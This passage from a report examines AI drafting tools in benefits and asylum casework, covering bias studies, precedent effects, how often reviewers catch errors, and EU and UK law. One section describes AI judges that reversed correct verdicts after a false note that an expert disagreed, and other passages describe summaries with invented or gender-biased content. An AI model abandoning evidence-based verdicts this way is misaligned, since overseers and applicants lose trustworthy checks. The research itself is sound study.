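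The psychologists answered yes 5.35 times on average, the physicians 3.67 times and the models 3.57 times, apparently out of ten cases each. The physicians and psychologists had rated people's level of functioning similarly, so they seem to have disagreed about the legal test. Most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean eating, washing, dressing and moving around, while most psychologists also counted emotional and social needs. The models' readings were closer to the physicians', and only two models mentioned psychological or social needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition but did not answer yes more often as a result.

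Wodziński and colleagues call the narrower reading "reductionist" and warn that AI could systematically deny support to people whose difficulties are social. It is less clear whether the models were wrong, because the Polish regulation refers to "an impairment of bodily function", which gives the physicians' reading some support. The practical problem is that a model's draft follows one side of a professional dispute without showing the caseworker that the dispute exists. A psychologist on the board might notice this, but a physician probably would not.

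The researchers also report that ratings of functioning did not predict the decisions of either the experts or the models, and conclude that both were inconsistent. But they seem to have compared each rater's totals across all cases. A physician could grant help to exactly the people she rated lowest, and this comparison might still show no relationship if she was stricter than her colleagues. The researchers also tried to sway the raters by listing a person's difficulties first or attaching an unhappy photograph. Neither had a significant effect, which is mildly reassuring, though the changes may have been too subtle and the samples were small.

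The models scored 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, and the experts scored 29. The scores were unrelated to how consistent the decisions were, so cautious wording in a draft is a poor reason to trust it.

The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are far newer than Rickman's, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since. The researchers ran each of the seven models three times and counted each run separately, so the 21 results are not independent.

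### How past decisions influence new drafts

Some drafting tools look up similar past cases before they write, as Nevada's does with earlier appeals. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how such cases affect a model's decisions. The requests were for refunds, insurance payments and relief from tax penalties, not welfare benefits, but the task of applying written rules to one person's facts was similar.

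The researchers took 65 close calls under nine real policies, which they had paraphrased. A request qualified if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the study, approved it on some tries and refused it on others. They then showed the model three past cases that closely resembled the request, and changed either the facts of those cases or the outcomes recorded for them. The request itself stayed the same. DeepSeek approved 55% of requests when it saw no past cases, and these shares when it did:

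| Outcome recorded for the past cases | Their facts supported approval | Their facts supported refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Refused | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from refused to approved raised approvals by 42 percentage points on average. One request was for a refund on a computer game that had lost its advertised co-op mode. DeepSeek refused it all six times when the three past cases were recorded as refused, and approved it all six times when the researchers changed only those outcomes. On the same policies, the effect was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of invented policies, it was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The study did not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models.

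The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When those cases showed no outcomes, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower for requests next to strong cases than for requests next to weak ones, perhaps because the request looked worse by comparison. People who independently judged 39 of the requests would have approved many of them. The effect was about as large on those as on the ones they would have refused, so it did not mainly screen out requests that deserved refusal.

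DeepSeek approved fewer of these requests when it was shown correctly decided past cases. It approved 55% with no past cases, 44% when the past cases were approvals, and 29% when they were refusals. This is a concern for any agency that hopes past cases will make decisions more consistent.

A drafting tool could spread a wrong decision to similar cases. Suppose three of the Colorado care worker's colleagues had already quit over the same unsafe staffing, and a caseworker refused all three claims because he overlooked their messages to the manager. When her claim arrived, the tool would retrieve theirs because they are so similar, and would be more likely to draft a refusal. If her caseworker signs the draft, the agency adds a fourth refusal to its records, and refusal appears even better supported when the next colleague claims. If one of the workers wins on appeal but the agency doesn't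 update the stored outcome, the old refusal continues to influence drafts.

The effect of past outcomes depends heavily on how similar the past cases are to the new request. When the past cases were close copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes moved approvals by only 9 points, and the researchers could not rule out zero effect. The effect was also small for requests that had a clear answer. The risk is therefore greatest for groups of near-identical claims that could reasonably be approved or refused, where a caseworker has little reason to find a refusal odd.

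Yao and colleagues tried having a model re-decide each past case from its facts before the tool used it. When a quarter of the stored outcomes were wrong at random, the bad records shifted decisions by 18 points. When the errors were concentrated in the cases the tool was most likely to retrieve, the shift was 40 points. Re-deciding the cases reduced the shift to 10 points or less in both situations. But the checking model also made errors, and the method fell short of its target on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts those errors. Hiding the stored outcomes worked about as well against random errors but less well against concentrated ones, and the facts of past cases still influence decisions under that method.

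### Who can detect each kind of error

These studies cover four kinds of error, which different people are in a position to see:

| Error | Caseworker | Applicant | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, such as suicidal thoughts nobody mentioned | Yes, by checking the draft against the file | Yes, if she sees the draft | Needed only to find how often it happens |
| Omission, such as a missing diagnosis | Only by reading the file itself | Often, if she sees the draft | Needed to find how often it happens and to whom |
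| Changed emphasis, such as "health complications" for delirium | Sometimes, but each sentence may be true | Sometimes, if she sees the draft | Yes, over many drafts |
| Unequal treatment, such as weaker descriptions of women | No | No | Yes, and nothing else can |

The influence of past cases belongs in the last row when it leads a tool to treat two similar applicants differently. A caseworker might see which past cases the tool retrieved, but not what it would have written with others. To find that out, an agency has to run the same claim again with different past cases.

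The easiest way to catch the first two kinds of error is to have applicants check the record, because they know what they said and what happened to them. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that patients in British healthcare often spotted wrong drug names and diagnoses in AI-written notes of their appointments. But asylum applicants in Britain can't check the summary because, as Illingworth notes, they never see it.

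Home Office specialists failed 45 of 203 live summaries, but they judged each one individually, which can't reveal unequal treatment however many they read. Rickman's method can reveal it, but would be harder to use on asylum claims. A care need is usually the same for a man and a woman, whereas an asylum applicant's sex or nationality can be the reason they are in danger. Changing either detail would often change the right answer, so the test would work only on parts of a claim where that detail makes no difference, such as how the summary describes muddled dates.

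## Whether reviewers catch the errors in a draft

Whether a drafting tool reduces wrong decisions depends largely on how often caseworkers catch the errors in its drafts.

### The final error rate

Suppose a tool's drafts are wrong at rate *d*. Reviewers notice and correct a share *c* of the wrong drafts (the catch rate), and spoil a share *f* of the right ones, for example by changing a correct finding. The share of signed decisions that are wrong is then:

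final error rate = d(1 − c) + (1 − d)f

The error rate with the tool is the share of cases in which reviewers fail to correct a wrong draft, plus the share in which they make a right draft wrong. The tool improves accuracy only if this total is lower than the error rate of caseworkers who work without it.

The table uses illustrative values of d = 0.10 and f = 0.01. A tool that just met Nevada's 90% target would have d = 0.10.

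| Share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct (c) | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 75% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.9% |

If reviewers catch 50% of errors, for instance, 59 people in 1,000 get a wrong decision, 50 because reviewers missed an error and nine because they changed a correct draft to a wrong one.

Whether 59 is a good result depends on how often the office makes wrong decisions without the tool. About 6% of the asylum decisions in the Home Office's quality sample probably had the wrong outcome. If caseworkers there erred at that rate without a tool, reviewers would have to catch 49% of this tool's wrong drafts to match it. In American food assistance (SNAP), about 17% of denials and similar decisions were wrong in substance. Compared with that rate, the same tool would reduce errors even if reviewers caught none of its wrong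 drafts.

Review can also introduce errors. Suppose a better tool gets only 2% of drafts wrong, while reviewers still fix 50% of the wrong drafts (c) and spoil 1% of the correct ones (f). Among 1,000 drafts, they would fix ten and spoil about ten, so the agency would make about as many errors if it accepted every draft.

The catch rate is also an average, so it can hide large differences between kinds of error. For example, 100 wrong drafts might include 50 with invented details and 50 with omissions. If reviewers catch 80% of the inventions and 20% of the omissions, the catch rate is 50%, but 40 of the 50 errors they miss are omissions.

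### Benefits caseworkers and wrong suggestions

The most direct evidence on caseworkers comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

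The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's written suggestion beside each question. Unlike in the Colorado trial, they planted errors, deciding in advance which of the 45 suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21, and using the most plausible wrong answers that language models had produced.

The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column applies the formula to these results to give the chatbot error rate above which caseworkers would do worse with suggestions than without them.

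| Questions | Correct answers, no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 19% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 44% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 83% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 64% |

Caseworkers caught only about 19% of the wrong suggestions. Some of the misses had little to do with the chatbot, because most caseworkers did not know the answers anyway. The easy questions better show how much the chatbot misled caseworkers. Three-quarters of the caseworkers who worked without the chatbot got these right, but wrong suggestions reduced the number of right answers by about three-fifths.

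The chatbot could still be useful despite the low catch rate. On hard questions, caseworkers working alone scored about as well as they would have by guessing, so even a poor chatbot improved their answers. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right more than about 81% of the time to help, though this threshold is rough because it comes from only four questions. The chatbot that Nava built for these organisations got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a subset that the researchers made open-ended. It presumably does better on easy questions.

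The 40% improvement that Digital Government Hub reports for Nava's chatbot appears to come from this trial. Average accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%, which is a relative increase of a little over 40%. The researchers set the accuracy of the suggestions themselves, so the trial did not measure Nava's live product. But suggestions that were 80 to 93% accurate raised scores by 24 points, so the 40% figure probably doesn't overstate the benefit of a chatbot about that accurate.

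Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04), and they were no more likely to follow an accurate chatbot than an inaccurate one. This is another reason to give little weight to the Home Office interviews in which users denied that the summaries had influenced them.

Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. They answered wrongly 27% of the time after seeing one, far above the 1% in the illustration. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than people following wrong suggestions. They are right about total accuracy on this test. But encouraging caseworkers to accept more suggestions would also lead them to accept more wrong ones, and an applicant may lose her food assistance as a result.

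The test differed from reviewing a draft in ways that probably lowered the catch rate. The researchers asked caseworkers to answer from memory, while someone reviewing a draft decision has the file. The participants also advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes, whereas government caseworkers specialise and have more training on SNAP. But the multiple-choice format probably made errors easier to catch, because it showed all the options, and an interview summary doesn't list the facts it omits.

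### Law students and debt cases

A trial with law students more closely resembled the review of a case file. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool for debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued had not responded. A court must still check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements before it awards the money. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, recommended whether to mark each of seven requirements as satisfied. It gave a short explanation and highlighted the quotes or tables it had relied on in the original document.

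The researchers randomly assigned 66 students to work with or without the tool. Everyone had 80 minutes of training, then reviewed 12 real cases with a limit of ten minutes each. The tool raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time by about a quarter.

Averaged over the seven requirements, the results were:

| Who decided | Wrong decisions per requirement |
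|---|---|
| Students alone | 11.6% |
| Tool alone | 7.3% |
| Students with the tool | 6.3% |

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but the students' error rate was only about one percentage point lower than the tool's, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the formula, if students caught half of the tool's mistakes, they removed about 3.7 percentage points of error and must have added back about 2.7 points by changing correct recommendations to wrong ones. Some of these added errors may come from the study's rule that any requirement a student left unfinished counted as satisfied.

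Students also relied on the tool somewhat too much. When it was wrong, students who saw its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than students who reviewed the same requirement alone. This affected few cases, and the gains from following correct recommendations were larger than the losses.

Much of the improvement in accuracy came from students rejecting fewer valid requests, which benefits the companies that buy up debts. Students with the tool also protected debtors somewhat better, catching 17 of 18 errors that should have reduced the debt, compared with 11 of 18 for students working alone. For defects that should have blocked the judgment, they caught nine of 11, compared with eight of 11 for students working alone, a difference too small to show whether the tool helped. A welfare agency should count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful awards, because a tool could improve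 overall accuracy without helping applicants.

The checks were mostly factual, such as whether the evidence supported the date of the last payment. An asylum caseworker may have to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth, which opening the cited page can't settle. The students were also new to the work. Experienced staff might spot more mistakes, or might need the tool less.

### Advice in the form of scores and predictions

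Much of the older research tested brief predictions or grades, which give a reviewer less to dispute than a drafted decision does. Its results are more mixed than one would expect from the usual warnings about automation bias.

In a 2023 article, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and described it as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source.

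The third experiment, with civil servants, showed neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal, which the researchers think may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for Dutch officials in ten years' time.

These null results concern the difference between deference to an algorithm and deference to a human expert, and do not establish how strongly people defer to either. A caseworker who would accept a wrongful refusal drafted by a colleague as readily as one drafted by a machine shows no special bias towards machines, but would still wrongly refuse the applicant.

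Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested a mock predictive policing system and found that Dutch police officers also used advice selectively, following recommendations that matched their intuition. Adding explanations did not increase their trust. This selectivity offers some protection against absurd advice, but little against a mistake the officer was already inclined to make.

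The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic system's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

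Participants followed both systems equally often, but even when a system graded one candidate clearly higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. The researchers interpreted this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic system's grades still affected decisions. Participants who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those who saw the grades discriminated against women and Italians.

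So a reviewer can ignore most of a tool's advice and still adopt its bias. This is worrying for tools like the one Rickman tested, which described women's care needs more mildly than men's. Participants in the Commission's study were warned and could see how the system graded gender, whereas a social worker who reads one mild summary gets no warning and cannot see how the tool treats gender.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong and more accurate when it was right. The participants were not caseworkers, but the pattern fits the Los Angeles results. Training that only raises or lowers trust would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

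### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on human review. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of such algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial tools by reassuring the public without fixing anything. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

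Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the tool. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the human reviewer.

There is strong evidence that officials also make mistakes without AI. When Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment, they found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In one random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds they audited, though six had serious defects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites studies of asylum decisions that found extreme differences between judges even though courts had assigned the cases at random. It also lists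 several experiments in which judges anchored on irrelevant numbers or earlier figures with no AI involved.

This reply refutes the view that any tool with imperfect review is unacceptable, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. An agency that knows its officials make mistakes still has to show that they make fewer with the tool. Applying the formula requires measured values for the tool, its reviewers and unaided staff, and neither Nevada nor the Home Office has published all three.

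An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, cites mixed evidence on whether people catch bad algorithmic advice. Child welfare experts have corrected it, but in the writers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The piece argues that developers should be required to test human oversight, which seems better than assuming either that it works or that it can't.

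Green's point about legitimacy also covers harms that the formula leaves out. A draft may correctly apply an unjust rule, as in the Dutch affair, or a bias may show up only across hundreds of drafts. Even a caseworker who reads each draft carefully can't fairly be held responsible for either.

### Deciding before reading the draft

One proposed safeguard is to have caseworkers record their own view before they open the draft. In the Los Angeles results, 75% of caseworkers knew the answers to easy questions, but only 30% gave them after reading a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. This suggests that if they had answered first, about three-quarters would have recorded a right answer that contradicted the chatbot's.

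They might still have abandoned it, but the caseworker and her supervisor would at least see the contradiction, and the supervisor could review every case in which a caseworker changed her mind to match the draft.

The police study points to a weakness in having reviewers record their own view before they see the draft. They may use the draft as confirmation when it agrees with them and dismiss it when it doesn't. A caseworker who wrongly disbelieved an applicant would then gain nothing from a draft that included the applicant's explanation. Recording a first view would therefore probably lead reviewers to catch a larger share of errors but also to spoil more good drafts, and an agency would have to measure both.

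How long it takes reviewers to form their own judgment before reading a draft depends on the task. A Nevada referee who has just heard the witnesses needs a minute to write down who she thinks should win and why. An asylum caseworker who did not conduct the interview would first have to read the whole transcript, which would take up most of the time the summary was meant to save. She could instead make her own notes first and then check them against the summary. Social Security's Insight software works in that order, commenting on a decision that the adjudicator has already written.

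### Links to the source passage

Explanations don't necessarily help a reviewer find errors. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations increased people's reliance on wrong recommendations, and others in which explanations that let people verify the answer reduced it. The difference seems important because a paragraph on why an applicant is not credible makes a refusal more persuasive, while a link to page 31 of the transcript lets the caseworker check whether he said what the draft claims.

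One tool first prompts the model to extract relevant quotes, then searches for each one in the original papers and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes its explanation from the remaining quotes. This should stop the model from inventing a quotation, though it could still misread a real one or miss the passage that matters.

The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it doesn't show how much the links contributed. That would require a third group who saw the same recommendations without the quotes. Gosciak and colleagues also suggest adding word-for-word policy citations to chatbot answers, and are now testing whether this improves accuracy. They point out that checking citations takes time and motivation. More than a third of their participants failed a demanding attention check.

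Related evidence suggests that keeping readers in the original document helps. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints themselves with AI highlighting. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This gives an agency considering interview summaries a reason to try highlighted transcripts first. The highlights might still draw a reviewer's attention away from an unmarked passage, but the reviewer could still read it in the transcript.

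Links do little to help reviewers notice omissions, because a missing fact has no link to click. The debt tool partly avoided this problem because it worked from a fixed checklist. When it found no evidence for a requirement, it had to mark that requirement as not satisfied, so the gap was visible. An asylum summary could also use fixed headings, such as threats, injuries and reasons for delay, and under each one either cite a passage or state that the tool had found none. A checklist still can't prompt a search for something its designers didn't anticipate.

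### Time to review and planted errors

Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt case, verifying more than a dozen requirements across some 55 pages, so they probably miss some errors. The students had up to ten minutes, and those working alone rejected eight of 11 cases with fatal defects. But the students also had a checklist and recent training, and they knew researchers would mark their answers, so the extra time alone doesn't explain their results.

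Students spent roughly 49 seconds on each requirement without the tool and 37 seconds with it, or about six minutes and just over four minutes for all seven requirements. The tool therefore brought them close to the pace the court already demands. If the court had responded by halving the time for each case, reviewers would have had too little time to open the quotes, which are the main protection against the tool's mistakes.

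More time does little to help a reviewer who has nothing to check the draft against. In the Los Angeles chatbot study, caseworkers took about as long with suggestions as without them (a median of roughly 37 seconds a question) and still missed most of the wrong suggestions. Nevada's estimate of 10 to 30 minutes for a review would be more informative if the agency also stated what referees must open and compare in that time.

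The most direct way for an agency to measure whether reviewers have enough time is to insert known mistakes into drafts, as Gosciak and colleagues did with their suggestions, and count how many the reviewers correct. The mistakes should include omissions and subtle changes of emphasis as well as invented facts, because a reviewer who catches every nonsensical sentence may not notice that a sentence is missing. The agency also needs to mix in correct drafts, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

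Planting errors in drafts might also keep reviewers alert, though the chatbot study did not test this. Caseworkers' willingness to follow suggestions did not change significantly over 45 questions, but those who had agreed more often up to a given point were slightly more likely to agree again. This bears on the fear in Nevada that reviewers will grow complacent, but a single sitting is too short to show what happens after a year of mostly good drafts.

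### A second model as checker

A second language model could read the file and check the draft before the caseworker does. It could check every case without getting tired, but it may defer to an earlier opinion much as people do.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges, which are models that decide whether another AI system has completed a task. The tasks involved software, databases and web searches, and the judges could inspect the evidence themselves, for instance by running code or querying a database. After recording each judge's verdict, the researchers repeated the case with one added sentence, which falsely stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

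That sentence led models to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the kind of task. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then failed the work because the supposed expert had. In 67 to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models in the study investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then dropped it. They reversed correct verdicts more often in cases where they had taken more steps to investigate.

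Even a reviewer's remark that he had "only skimmed" the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. In a related test, opinions attributed to an expert had the most influence, and those attributed to another AI judge had the least, though their influence was still substantial. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. If that carried over to casework, a checker would be easier to talk into a wrongful refusal than a wrongful award. The study gives no direct evidence on that, and newer models are available than the ones it tested.

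The researchers tried four fixes on one of the Claude models:

| Fix | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Written guidance distilled from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to audit failures | 16% | 29% |

The simple warning worked best against harmful reversals, but it also removed more than half of the useful ones. It may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing exactly what kind of false claim the model would face. Requiring the judge to cite evidence barely helped, which suggests that citations alone may not make a model's review reliable.

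A draft refusal, like the false note, shows the checker what somebody has already concluded. An agency could avoid much of this problem by first having the second model read the file without the draft and list the facts that bear on the claim. Ordinary software or a caseworker would then compare that list with the draft. If the list includes a death threat and the draft doesn't, the caseworker has a specific passage to look up. The two models may still overlook the same fact, particularly if they come from the same developer, so the agency would need to plant omissions to find out how often that happens.

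## What the law requires when AI helps prepare a decision

Agencies usually defend drafting tools by saying that a human makes the decision. The legal strength of this defence depends on the rule. European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, so the restriction does not apply when a caseworker really makes the decision. The EU's AI Act regulates tools mainly by their purpose, so a caseworker's signature changes little. Canadian and US federal policies depend on how much the tool contributes. Agencies in all these places also have much older duties to consider the evidence and give reasons, whoever or whatever wrote the draft.

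### The AI Act's categories for benefits and asylum

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. Agencies may still use high-risk systems, but developers must test and document them, and agencies must supervise them. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. They also include systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

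According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk because it doesn't change what the system is for. One of the high-risk examples is a system that recommends to a case handler whether to pay unemployment benefit, much as Nevada's tool does on appeal. Another is a system that flags sickness benefit claims for a person to investigate. The Dutch childcare model would therefore very probably have been high-risk, even though an employee reviewed the files it selected.

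### The exemption for preparatory work

The Act exempts a system in one of these categories from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, improves finished human work, or looks for patterns in past decisions. The developer judges whether its system qualifies, but it can't claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

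The draft guidelines interpret the exemption narrowly. Their examples, applied to casework, produce roughly this division:

| Task | Probably exempt | Probably high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search | Gives general references to the law and guidance | Answers legal questions about a particular claim |
| Interview summary | Restates the account neutrally | Adds content, assesses credibility or links the account to the law |
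| Comparing statements | Highlights word-for-word differences | Judges which differences matter |
| Writing the decision | Corrects the grammar after the caseworker has decided | Supplies reasons the caseworker did not state |
| Proposing an outcome | No example | Recommends granting or refusing the claim |

A policy chatbot may or may not be exempt, because caseworkers can ask it both general questions and questions about a particular applicant. The classification depends on the developer's intended purpose, so a developer might keep the exemption by telling caseworkers to ask only general questions, even if they don't comply.

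A tool like the Home Office's interview summariser would probably be exempt if an EU country used it. The European Commission also exempts summaries of a conversation that the case handler attended and can check, and summaries of medical reports if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports.

This treatment of summaries is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not count as performing a narrow procedural task, because the labels influence the assessment. But a program that shortens a 50-page transcript also separates useful from less useful material by leaving sentences out. The asylum example rules out adding content but does not mention omissions. Even the rule on added content may not achieve much, because no developer intends its tool to invent facts, such as a second arrest.

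The exemption removes the Act's requirements on accuracy and bias. If a Dutch or German council used a model like Gemma to summarise care notes, the tool could qualify as exempt even though it describes women's needs in milder terms than men's.

Agencies cannot always avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, because the draft guidelines treat tools that jointly influence a decision as one system. A summariser would lose its exemption if it fed an assistant that writes refusal reasons. But an agency may assess "truly separable" tools one at a time if it puts them into service independently. This distinction could be difficult to apply to the Home Office's tools for interview summaries, country information and letters, since a caseworker could use all three on the same claim without any technical connection between them.

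These guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

### What high-risk status adds, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement applies particularly to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits drafting tools well.

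Awareness is a weak protection, though. In the Los Angeles chatbot trial, caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch, or require agencies to measure how many they do catch.

Agencies that use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people will also have to tell them so. Someone who receives an adverse decision based on the system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither rule applies to an exempt summariser.

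These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponing them entered into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the rules will apply to benefits and asylum from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so some agencies may have longer.

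*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the changes, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research.

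Two other amendments affect caseworkers. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. They may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in systems that are not high-risk, if this is strictly necessary. That could give an agency a legal basis for testing an exempt summariser for unequal treatment.

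Johari, who teaches law at Jindal Global Law School in India, argues that the delay leaves asylum seekers without a binding requirement that the system summarising their testimony be accurate or suited to people like them. He says governments must still keep an accurate record, because international law forbids returning people to persecution. His concern about accuracy is reasonable, but if the Commission's draft stands, a neutral summariser will be exempt even after the delay ends in December 2027. The exemption may therefore matter more for these tools than the delay.

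Johari also criticises the Act for letting governments drop a requirement that two people verify a system's output in asylum cases. The requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it would not have protected applicants from a bad summary.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency that gives a caseworker an AI draft would normally argue that the article doesn't apply, because the caseworker makes the decision.

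The EU Court of Justice weakened this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain the decision, and it would not have the information SCHUFA held.

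A draft that proposes an outcome resembles the SCHUFA score if caseworkers routinely follow it. A recommended disability budget, like the one Australian delegates receive, is more similar because it is a single figure. An ordinary interview summary is less similar, since it does not rate the applicant or predict anything. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, so a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies when the tool and the caseworker are in the same agency.

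How strongly caseworkers draw on drafts is partly a question of fact. Colorado's caseworkers edited most of the drafted questions, which suggests that they were exercising their own judgement. If caseworkers at another agency signed 95% of drafts unchanged, they might be relying on the drafts too heavily, or the drafts might be good. The catch rate would be better evidence, because it measures how often caseworkers catch the errors in drafts. An applicant is unlikely to have either figure.

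People can also use the GDPR to see and correct their personal data, even when a human makes the decision. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that applicants for Dutch residence permits were entitled to the facts about themselves in an official's internal case notes, but not to the legal analysis as such. By that reasoning, an asylum applicant could see and correct a statement that police had arrested him twice. It is less clear whether he could see comments on his credibility in a draft, because the court has since treated some assessments of a person as personal data.

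### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. The Act relaxed the general restrictions on solely automated decisions. It kept tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as a person's religion, politics or health, and asylum interviews contain a lot of this data.

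If caseworkers follow the Home Office's instruction to read all the evidence, their decisions will very likely pass this test. It is less clear whether a decision would pass if the caseworker relied on the summary alone. She might think carefully about the claim and reach her own conclusion, but from an incomplete account. Other parts of British law deal with that problem more directly.

### The legal opinion on the Home Office's tools

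The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, to assess the Home Office's summary and search tools. They signed their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, in February 2026, and the group published it in March. The opinion is legal advice, not a court ruling. The group believes it opens the way for asylum applicants to bring challenges, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

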